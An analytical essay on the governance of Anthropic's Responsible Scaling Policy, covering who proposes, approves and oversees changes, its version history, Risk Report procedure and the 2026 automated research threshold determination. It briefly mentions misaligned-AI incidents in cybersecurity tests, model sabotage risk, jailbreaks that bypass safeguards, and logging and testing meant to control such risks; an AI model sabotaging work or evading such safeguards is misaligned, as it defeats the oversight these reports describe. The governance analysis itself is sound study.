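# Who governs Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: drafting, approval, revision and oversight

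## The policy and the people with a role in it

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is Anthropic's voluntary rulebook for assessing and managing catastrophic risks from its Claude AI models. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since, including five times in 2026. The latest known version, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses "catastrophic" only for the most severe harms, such as existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems." Anthropic deals with lesser harms through its usage policy and other work. Where a law such as California's SB 53 goes further than the RSP or differs from it, the company addresses that law in separate documents. Anthropic wrote the RSP for itself and can rewrite it, so it matters a good deal who holds which powers over the text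 and over the decisions made under it.

### How the policy changed form

Versions 1 and 2 tied protections to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, such as being able to give significant help to someone with an undergraduate science degree who wants to make and use a biological weapon. Each threshold called for a numbered set of protections, an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, which has applied to Anthropic's strongest models since May 2025, includes filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and tighter security around the models. If a model reached a threshold, the matching protections had to be in place before Anthropic went further. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes how version 1 committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place in time.

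Version 2.0, of October 2024, loosened the testing requirements. Instead of running tests fixed in advance, staff had to make a case that a model was still far enough from the threshold. The policy still made training and deployment conditional on safeguards. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

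Version 3.0, released in February 2026, removed the link for future models, along with the unconditional pledge to pause. Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every leading developer. It says that if one company pauses development to build safeguards while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful company will lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concedes that this has not happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

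The policy replaced its old structure partly with a table. For each of four thresholds (two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, one for automated research), the table lists in separate columns what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to meet the industry recommendations alone. The policy also requires a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Every three to six months, the company must publish a Risk Report, an assessment of the risks from its models and of whether the benefits justify them.

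The two columns differ widely on the threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier pace and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic recommends that a developer then make a strong argument that even users or thieves backed by a leading state could not do catastrophic harm with its models. That would probably require security at around level 4 on a scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which means withstanding most standard operations by the most capable hacking organizations. At the same threshold, Anthropic itself plans to complete some ambitious security research projects, log and analyse its critical AI development work, test its models and safeguards, and publish what it finds.

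This changes what the people in charge have to decide. Under the old form of the policy, they mostly had to decide whether a model had reached a threshold and whether the required protections were working. That also took judgment, but the policy had already set the consequence of a "yes". Now they have to decide whether an argument about the remaining risk is good enough to justify going ahead.

### The people

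Four parties have a formal role: the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Dario Amodei, one of Anthropic's seven co-founders, is its chief executive (CEO) and a director. The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. Two other co-founders have held that post: Sam McCandlish was the first, and Jared Kaplan took over in October 2024. Version 3.4 does not name the officer, so it is not certain that Kaplan still holds the post. Its governance section has no rule on who appoints or dismisses the officer.

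The board of directors (the Board) had seven seats in early October 2026, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post based largely on the company's charter. Holders of common stock had elected Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and investors with preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi. The Trust had the right to fill the other four seats. It had chosen Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. The fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

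The vacancy left the Board with six directors, three of them the Trust's. Under the charter at the time, the CEO broke ties, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. If the Board split evenly on a change to the RSP that Amodei had proposed, he could in principle have cast the deciding vote, unless proposing it counted as a conflict of interest. That charter predates Anthropic's share offering, and loops expected the company to amend it again before the offering closed.

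The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT, or the Trust) is a body of trustees who hold no equity in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, though loops notes that the trust agreement, which was not public in early October, might contain further rules. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, listed the trustees in late October 2026:

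- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in July
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, who joined in October

The Trust had four trustees and an empty fifth seat, and none of the four has made a career in AI safety research. Stubbs probably comes closest. He had been senior adviser on generative AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, where he helped secure access to models including Claude, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not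 like an AI safety body. That is a fair worry, because some of the trustees' decisions under the RSP depend on technical arguments about what a model can do.

### Five powers

It is easy to blur the roles by saying that all four parties "oversee" the policy. The text of version 3.4 gives them powers of quite different strength:

- To propose is to put a change forward for decision. The policy provides no other route by which a change can begin.
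- To approve is to give a consent without which the decision cannot go ahead. Anyone who holds this power can also block.
- To be consulted is to have a right to give a view before the decision. The people deciding may then ignore it.
- To be notified is to learn of a decision after someone else has made it.
- To demand a review is to oblige Anthropic to have outside experts assess a Risk Report. The demand does not suspend or reverse any decision.

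In the table below, a "marginal risk analysis" is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little risk, given the risk that other developers' models pose anyway.

| Decision | CEO and RSO | Board | Trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change to the policy | Propose | Approves | Consulted |
| Ordinary Risk Report | Approve | Notified | Notified; can demand a review |
| Risk Report in which marginal risk analysis plays a major role | Approve | Must also approve | Must also approve; can demand a review |
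| Choice of external reviewers | No separate role (Anthropic selects) | Consulted | Approves |

Anthropic's internal experts draft a Risk Report, and colleagues comment on its weaknesses. The CEO and the RSO then decide whether the assessment is adequate and, in the same step, make the final decision on any related plans to develop or release models. In the ordinary case, the Board and the Trust, which sit above both executives, receive the report, the decision and the internal comments only afterwards.

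Marginal risk analysis gets stricter treatment. A company that wants to keep up with its rivals can always cite them as a reason to go ahead. When that argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, both the Board and the Trust have to agree. This is the only place in the table where the Trust can block a decision about Anthropic's own models. Anthropic (2026) lists the Trust's right to demand reviews and its approval of reviewers among the changes in version 3.2 (April 2026).

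### What the Responsible Scaling Officer does

Version 3.4 gives the RSO six duties, and Anthropic notes that the list is not exhaustive:

1. proposing updates to the policy as needed
2. approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, on the basis of the risk assessments
3. reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy
4. overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether it allocates enough resources
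5. receiving and addressing reports of possible noncompliance
6. making judgment calls on how to interpret and apply the policy

One person, the RSO, helps propose the rules, interprets them, approves deployments under them and receives complaints that someone has broken them. An employee who thought a release had breached the policy might therefore be complaining to the person who interpreted the policy and approved the release. There is a case for this arrangement, because somebody has to settle ambiguities quickly, and an officer who knows the policy well and can block a deployment is more useful than one who can only advise. The RSO also doesn't decide the largest questions alone, since the CEO shares approval of Risk Reports and the Board has to approve changes to the policy. Staff can also take complaints to someone else. But the CEO is hardly an independent check on the RSO, because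 the two make the main decisions together.

The sixth duty can affect how the powers in the table are applied. Version 3.4 contains no test for when marginal risk analysis plays a "major role" in a decision, and no rule on who decides. By default that looks like a question of interpretation, which would leave it to the RSO. If the RSO judged the role to be minor, the CEO and the RSO could approve the report themselves, and the Board and the Trust would be told afterwards.

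### Who controls the Board

The Board approves every change to the RSP. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes who controls the Board. Anthropic filed this preliminary prospectus on October 26, before selling shares to the public, and announced on November 20 that the offering had closed (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. The Trust holds the single share of Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove a majority of these directors but gives it no vote on general shareholder business. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds the single share of Class F stock, which carries 50.1% of the votes on nearly everything else, including the election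 of the remaining directors. Neither share has any economic value. Public shareholders can vote but generally cannot change the outcome.

A majority of the founders must agree on how to vote their share. If they don't, Lichtenberg explains, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven as members for 90 days. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) names the initial members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, McCandlish, Kaplan, Christopher Olah, Jack Clark and Tom Brown. The list includes the CEO and both known holders of the RSO post. The people who propose changes to the policy and approve ordinary Risk Reports have therefore come from the same small group that controls the general shareholder vote.

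That vote does not directly affect the RSP, because shareholders do not approve the policy. The Trust's influence is also indirect. Popular AI points out that Anthropic's prospectus says the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, so apart from their rights under the RSP, they influence the company mainly by giving advice and choosing directors. A director elected by the Trust can still vote for a change the trustees dislike, though the Trust could later remove that director.

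Who can remove each of the Trust's powers depends on where that power comes from. Its rights over Risk Reports and reviewers exist only in the RSP, so the CEO and the RSO could propose deleting them, and the Board could agree after consulting the Trust, without needing its consent. In practice this is unlikely because the Trust can appoint a majority of the Board, at least when it has filled those seats.

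The Trust's right to elect directors has a firmer basis in the company's charter. Before the offering, loops found nothing in the charter that let other shareholders override the Trust. Converting the Trust's special stock into ordinary shares required its consent and that of large majorities of several classes of shareholders. But loops presumed that the unpublished trust agreement let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the Trust.

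On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees support them. The employees would presumably vote through Class E stock, which Anthropic issues to staff other than the co-founders and which carries votes only on "certain limited matters". Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported in September that such stock would serve as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders cannot remove the Trust's power over the Board without the support of employees, who work for a company the founders run.

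## Who writes and approves changes to the policy

Under the RSP, the CEO and the RSO propose changes to the policy, and the Board approves them in consultation with the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a change log. The rule makes no exception for small edits, so on paper even correcting a typo needs the Board's approval.

The rule does not require a special majority of the Board, a waiting period or public comment. A change does not have to meet any standard, such as keeping risk at or below its earlier level. The policy does not define consultation, so it is unclear whether the trustees must see a draft or how long they get to consider it.

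*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical commentary on version 2.0, quotes almost the same rule from that version. Under version 2.0, Anthropic promised to update the public text before any change took effect. Now it may publish a change the day it takes effect, so outsiders may first see a new rule when it is already in force.

### The authors and the versions

Version 3.4 lists no authors. The idea for the policy came partly from outside Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), Holden Karnofsky recalls that in 2023 he and METR, a nonprofit then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, developed the concept and pitched it to AI companies. Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the RSP. In version 2.2, Anthropic credited METR's framework and described its own policy as designed in the same spirit. Neither account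 names the people at Anthropic who turned the framework into the text of version 1.0.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Ended fixed tests and the Board's advance approval of them |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Added and split thresholds; dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
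| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Narrowed the group of insiders that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Rewrote the whole policy; dropped the pledge not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clarified the automated research threshold and Anthropic's freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Gave the Trust new rights over outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
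| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Reworded the automated research threshold; stopped requiring fully unredacted Risk Reports to go to all regular-clearance staff |

### What the Board gave up in 2024

Under version 1.0, the Board approved the tests for dangerous abilities in advance, but version 2.0 ended this. Anthropic said that its most accurate tests changed too often for advance approval to be practical, and that tests fixed beforehand could miss new risks or be too cautious.

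Version 1.0 specified some placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could act autonomously. Staff replaced them with tests they considered better, and Anthropic later acknowledged that, on one reading of the policy, this change required a formal amendment. There seems to be little reason for a company's directors to vote each time an evaluation team improves a test.

But the change did give management more power, because fewer important decisions now fell under the amendment rule, which stayed much the same. Before version 2.0, the tests were part of what the Board approved, so management could not change how it measured a model without the Board's approval. Afterward, the Board still voted on the wording of each threshold, but the CEO and the RSO decided whether the evidence showed that a model was safely below it. Anthropic also removed some specific numbers from the text, including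 a sixfold buffer that testing was supposed to leave between a current model and the next danger level. It said the science was not mature enough to predict such margins with confidence.

### The promise to define ASL-4

In 2023 Anthropic promised that before it trained models requiring ASL-3, it would define the capabilities that called for ASL-4, along with "warning sign" evaluations to detect them. The aim was to settle the next set of rules before the company needed them. Version 2.1 dropped the promise. Anthropic argued that dangerous capabilities do not fall into neat levels, so keeping the promise would add needless complexity. Instead, it committed to reconsidering the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

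The change log inside the policy document records that version 2.1 replaced an earlier promise with a new general commitment. The summary on Anthropic's website describes that version as "minor updates" and lists the new thresholds and the new commitment, but omits the earlier promise.

The omission caused a dispute in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections and a journalist asked what had happened to the ASL-4 definitions. A spokesperson said the levels now referred to increasingly strict safeguards and no longer required standards defined in advance. The spokesperson also pointed to the old versions on the company's website. Anthropic later added that the current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4.

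That was true, but it answered only part of the complaint. Version 2.2 does describe a weapons threshold at which Anthropic expected to need ASL-4: the ability to substantially help the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. Anthropic promised more information about the protections in a future update. But its 2023 promise had covered evaluations as well as thresholds. Anthropic followed its disclosure rule, since the change was in the log, but someone who relied on the company's own summary would have missed it.

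### Version 2.2 and the insiders

Six weeks after version 2.1, Anthropic changed a footnote and narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security has to stop. ASL-3 security is meant to prevent most attackers from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The policy had previously made an explicit exception only for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state was behind them.

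Anthropic defined "sophisticated" insiders by their access more than their skill. The term covered any insider who had standing access to systems that process model weights, or who could request temporary access. Critics pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how many employees this included. Anthropic called the change a minor revision and activated ASL-3 eight days later.

Anthropic's official reasoning is plausible. For biological weapons, it was worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards) than through theft. It also argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not change the overall risk much. But this does not explain why the edit came in the week before the standard took effect.

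The change to the ASL-3 security standard may have been a clarification. Karnofsky writes that people disagreed about what the standard was supposed to mean. Some thought it had to stop even skilled technical staff who were authorized to use the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably meets. *Activating ASL3 Protections* says Anthropic chose to launch Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 before it was sure the model needed it.

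Even so, not amending the policy could have had serious consequences for Anthropic. If a model needed ASL-3 and the company could not provide it, version 2.2 let the CEO and the RSO approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those failed too, Anthropic would have had to withdraw the model or delete its weights, depending on which protection was missing. It also could not train an equally capable or stronger model until the security standard was in place. It isn't known whether Anthropic would have met the older, stricter reading, but if not, changing a footnote was much easier than complying.

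### How the pledge to pause came out

In February 2025, Karnofsky began pushing for what became version 3.0, and he led the work on it. He was an adviser reporting to the RSO, so the formal proposal had to come from the RSO and Dario Amodei. Executives discussed the rewrite for nearly a year. Dario Amodei made the decision in February 2026, and the Board approved it unanimously. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, who sits on the Board and, according to Anthropic's prospectus, now chairs it. Chris Painter of METR saw an early draft, but METR had no vote.

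Karnofsky's case for the change starts from three aims he had for such policies: pushing companies to work urgently on safeguards, trying out practices that regulators could later require, and building agreement about the risks. He says a voluntary pause by one company was never a core aim. He thinks the old policy partly achieved the first aim. In his view, Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks aimed at weapons information better than they would have without the policy, because the goal was public and many teams had to cooperate to reach it.

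People generally understood ASL-4 and above to require protecting model weights from state-backed hackers. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within about two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build that security in time without a pause, possibly lasting years, or a comparable slowdown.

He also thought the old rule was distorting the company's judgment. If Anthropic had found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to stop or slow down alone, and he describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the model had not crossed it. He does not think the company made unreasonable calls. He also thinks a pause would not have persuaded anyone else, because Anthropic could be unable to show that a model was safe and still be far from able to show that it was dangerous. More than nine months after activating ASL-3,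 and despite a well-funded randomized trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk it was guarding against was high.

His argument is serious, and unusually frank for one from inside a company. But Anthropic could have addressed the pressure he describes by having someone who wouldn't suffer from a "yes" decide whether a model has crossed a line. Instead, it removed the consequence of a "yes" and left the decision with the same executives.

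Some commitments to delay remain in an appendix, and they depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic is about to have a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed to match their standard of safety. If a rival adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to do so, but not necessarily to delay. Karnofsky expects these provisions, as written, to do little good or harm, because it is very hard for a company to know what its competitors are doing.

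Five weeks later, version 3.1 added a sentence clarifying that Anthropic remains free to pause in other cases and would strongly consider doing so. The sentence describes the company's options, and no outsider could hold the company to it.

GovAI concluded that, on balance, it was better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it would not follow in practice. But it worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

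The trustees' views are much less clear. The Board had to consult them, but nothing required anyone to publish their advice. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) closes with a commentary from the Trust, so the trustees do have a place to speak publicly. The best indirect evidence of their views is the Board's vote, which was unanimous, so the directors the Trust had chosen supported dropping the pledge. That suggests the trustees did not strongly object, though some may have disagreed.

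### Version 3.2 and the Trust

Two months after the rewrite, Anthropic used the same amendment rule to transfer some of its power to the Trust. Version 3.2 gave the Trust rights over outside reviews and required regular briefings for the trustees.

The review rights partly filled a gap that Karnofsky had conceded in February. Version 3.0 required outside review only at a very high level of capability, and he thought this threshold should ideally have been somewhat lower. He explained that reviewers would see highly sensitive material and could criticize the company in public, while Anthropic had little experience of the process and might struggle to find reviewers without ties to its staff. Version 3.2 kept the threshold for compulsory review, but the Trust no longer has to wait until it is reached to get an outside review.

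So revisions do not always loosen the policy. It is not known whether the trustees asked for these rights or management offered them. If the trustees asked, that would be the clearest sign so far that consulting the Trust can change the text.

### Can a policy bind the people who can change it?

Critics of the RSP had long doubted that it would hold once it became costly, and many saw version 3.0 as proof. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

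1. A commitment binds its maker only if the maker cannot cancel it at will.
2. The people whom the RSP is supposed to restrain can amend it.
3. So the RSP does not bind them.

Karnofsky rejects the idea that Anthropic can revise the policy whenever it likes. It took him a year of effort to get version 3.0 through, and he would like future revisions to meet somewhat less resistance, though still some. His experience is evidence of real resistance, at least to a change this large, but it must have come from colleagues, because the written rule hardly provides any. Under the same rule, version 3.1 followed 3.0 after 37 days, and version 3.2 followed 27 days later. If Anthropic's staff or leadership came to care less about the policy, the resistance could disappear without any change to the text.

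Publicity is another obstacle, because Anthropic cannot change the policy in secret without breaking it, and people trust a company less when it publicly loosens its safety rules. Karnofsky, however, wants people to judge each revision on its merits and not presume that loosening a commitment is bad. Critics reply that public anger is the main penalty for breaking a voluntary policy. If everyone took Karnofsky's advice, a company could break a promise without penalty as long as it had a decent argument. I think the critics are right about this, even if the argument for version 3.0 was a good one.

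The second premise also omits the Trust's influence over the Board. Trustees could try to stop a change through the directors they elect, but there is no public case of this. Every director voted for the most important change so far.

Karnofsky's other defence is that the pledge always had an escape clause. In its original 2023 proposal, METR suggested that companies reserve the right to continue if rivals' work posed unacceptable risks and the companies had exhausted other ways of preventing them, provided they openly admitted that continuing was no longer safe. Under a similar footnote in version 2 of the RSP, Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest heavily in making the case for regulation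 to the US government.

A careful reader therefore had no reason to think the pledge was absolute. But the footnote described a narrow, conditional exception, and instead of using it, Anthropic rewrote the policy before the situation arose. Karnofsky considered holding the new version back until the company needed the exception. He decided against it because staff would have had two incompatible plans to work from, and a last-minute change would have taught other developers that they could drop such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

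Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the online forum where much of this debate took place, objects that Anthropic's employees had described the policy differently. By his account, they told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company and that he should hold Anthropic to it. He exempts Karnofsky, whose statements to him had been consistent. Habryka argues that if the pledge depended on what other companies did, or on whether Anthropic's leadership still thought a pause was wise, the company could have written that into the policy from the start.

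Karnofsky answers that he has seen few specifics about who promised what, or who made important plans because of it. He concedes that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that." The official text also supports Habryka on this point, since Anthropic put the commitment in the opening sentence of version 2.2 and the provision for departing from it in a footnote.

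The critics' first premise is too strong as a general claim. A legislature can repeal a law, but people must obey it until it does. The RSP has had some force of this kind inside Anthropic. Karnofsky describes colleagues who hesitated to weaken a safeguard because they would have to explain the change in the next public report. Those colleagues could not amend the policy themselves. The pledge to pause was different because it was a promise about what the company's leaders would do when keeping it became very expensive, and those leaders could propose removing it.

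## Who decides whether the policy is being followed

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed a capability threshold, whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and whether anyone has broken a rule. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) make the first two decisions when they approve a Risk Report. Suspected rule-breaking goes through a separate complaints process.

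The answers can differ because a company can cross a threshold while its safeguards keep the risk low. It can also break a rule without causing harm, for instance by finishing a test a few days late.

### How a Risk Report becomes a decision

A Risk Report describes Anthropic's models as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. It covers every released model. It also covers internal models if Anthropic decides that their risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports. Any model doing large-scale research fully autonomously counts automatically. The report then goes through these steps:

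1. Internal experts assess the risks and write a draft. For each threat, they estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and discuss whether Anthropic has crossed the relevant threshold. They also have to explain whether the benefits justify the risks.
2. Colleagues look for weak methods, gaps and missing evidence. The experts may revise the draft in response, but they don't have to. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
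3. The CEO and the RSO make the final decision on the report and any related plans.
4. They send the decision, the report and the comments to the Board and the Trust, whose approval they need only if marginal risk analysis plays a major role.

The policy sets no maximum level of risk for the executives to apply. Directors and trustees receive the comments and can see what colleagues disputed, though usually after the decision.

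Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* gives a rare view of such a dispute. It raised the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests, although Anthropic wrote that its own arguments probably still supported "very low". Senior people had argued on both sides, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

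That detail came from a copy of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model. Anthropic gave it access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything. The model noted its conflict of interest and judged the section largely faithful, but called one part too reassuring and objected to the complete redaction of an incident it considered among the most informative. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but went ahead with publication, saying that with more time it would have been worth addressing two of them in more detail.

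### The automated research threshold

Anthropic admits that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". For models that could replace its researchers and engineers, a competitive cost means one within a factor of five. The other way to meet the threshold, a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, has three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and also at double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
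- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

"Double the rate of progress" means two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, developers use three times as much computing power in an ordinary year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a 3 × 3 = 9-fold "effective scaleup". Because the gains multiply, doubling the rate means a 9 × 9 = 81-fold scaleup in one year, not an 18-fold one. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

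Under the July 2026 rewording, steady or slowing AI progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI tools. Anthropic's reason is that AI's contribution might only be offsetting a slowdown elsewhere, in which case the trend could continue. It wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, which speeds it up further. That is a reasonable aim, but it means AI could be responsible for much of Anthropic's progress without meeting this test.

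The new wording took effect on July 8, a week before the August report's coverage date, so the CEO and the RSO were soon applying a definition they had just proposed. Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the new wording harder to parse but fine. The blogger expects any leading company to change or sidestep a threshold when crossing it seems harmless, and to act cautiously if a model is obviously risky but hasn't technically crossed the threshold.

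Some evidence supports the more favourable half of that prediction. In February 2026, under the old policy, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the corresponding threshold. It conceded that a crossing was getting harder to rule out and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models of that strength.

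### From "less than a factor of 2" to "met"

In the public August report, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators showed AI progress speeding up "by less than a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes Anthropic's central estimate as just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two.

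METR, which had read the private version, published its conclusions on November 5 in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. In the policy's example, that factor would mean a scale-up of about 76-fold in a year instead of 81-fold.

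"Less than a factor of 2" was therefore accurate but not very informative, since it would also have been true of a factor of 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. But it did not accuse Anthropic of getting the answer wrong, and most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July 15.

METR published a wider study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Brinsa, most of the team thought Anthropic's models were now improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. METR estimated, roughly and subjectively, that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase.

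This does not automatically satisfy the policy's test. Anthropic has to compare its current pace with its fastest extended period without much help from AI, and its progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. Reasonable readers can disagree about whether the test was met. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra concluded from METR's study and the policy text that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and was speaking for herself.

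Anthropic's position changed within days, in successive versions of its prospectus. On November 2 it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and acknowledged that it had in the past failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterward. On November 9 it wrote that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had not met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. On November 10 it wrote that it had determined the threshold was met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

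The last two statements are compatible, because the policy lets Anthropic act on a doubling it expects. That rule makes sense because, as Zinner points out, by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already finished, so a safety decision that waits for the results could come too late. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. It had also stopped METR from publishing forecasts of future models' performance.

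Anthropic's wording does not identify who made the determination. Under the Risk Report procedure, the CEO and the RSO would make it. Brinsa names Sam McCandlish as the RSO in November 2026, which would mean he had returned to the post he held before Jared Kaplan. In response to METR's study, McCandlish said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but it was hard to say exactly how much.

Two days after the filing, Zinner found no separate announcement of the company's decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The policy doesn't require one. Anthropic must publish an extra analysis between Risk Reports when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Neither rule covers a finding about the company's overall pace.

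### What the determination triggers

On November 10 Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". Those implications depend on which part of the policy applies, because some provisions refer to the threshold and others to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold.

| Provision | Condition | Does it apply when no current model has crossed? |
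| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's own safety plans | Anthropic determines that the threshold is met | Yes, on a plain reading |
| Compulsory external review | A heavily redacted Risk Report covers a highly capable model | Apparently not |
| Promises to delay | Anthropic has such a model or will imminently develop one, and has strong evidence about its competitors | Possibly |

The safety plans include the security research and logging described earlier. Anthropic also intends to make its own testers better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programs combined. The policy sets no deadlines for these plans. The next Risk Report, which should describe progress on them, is due by mid-February 2027.

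The rule on external review seems to have a gap. The threshold concerns the pace of progress across a company and a series of models, so Anthropic can find that it has met the threshold without finding that any particular model has. On a literal reading, it could then publish a heavily redacted report on its current models without the compulsory review. A broader reading would treat the models driving the acceleration as highly capable. The RSO is responsible for choosing between these readings, but the Trust could demand a review in either case.

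The promises to delay depend less on a current model, because they also cover one that Anthropic "will imminently develop". But they depend on evidence about competitors, and Anthropic will often lack that evidence.

It is unclear whether those promises had anything to do with the six-week release delay that Anthropic announced on November 30. Unless Anthropic relied on one of them, the policy did not require the delay, and it is better understood as a discretionary choice. Even a discretionary delay would not formally be the CEO's decision alone, because under the policy the CEO and the RSO decide on release plans together.

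### Reporting a suspected breach

Staff who think someone has broken the policy can report it anonymously or under their own names. They can choose who receives it, and the options must include the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a member of the Board. The policy has no matching rule for complaints about the CEO.

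Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, correct any problem it confirms, and keep a record of each report and the findings. The Board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including those that Anthropic did not substantiate. If the company confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the Board. The company "may" also tell the public, but the policy does not require it to tell the Trust.

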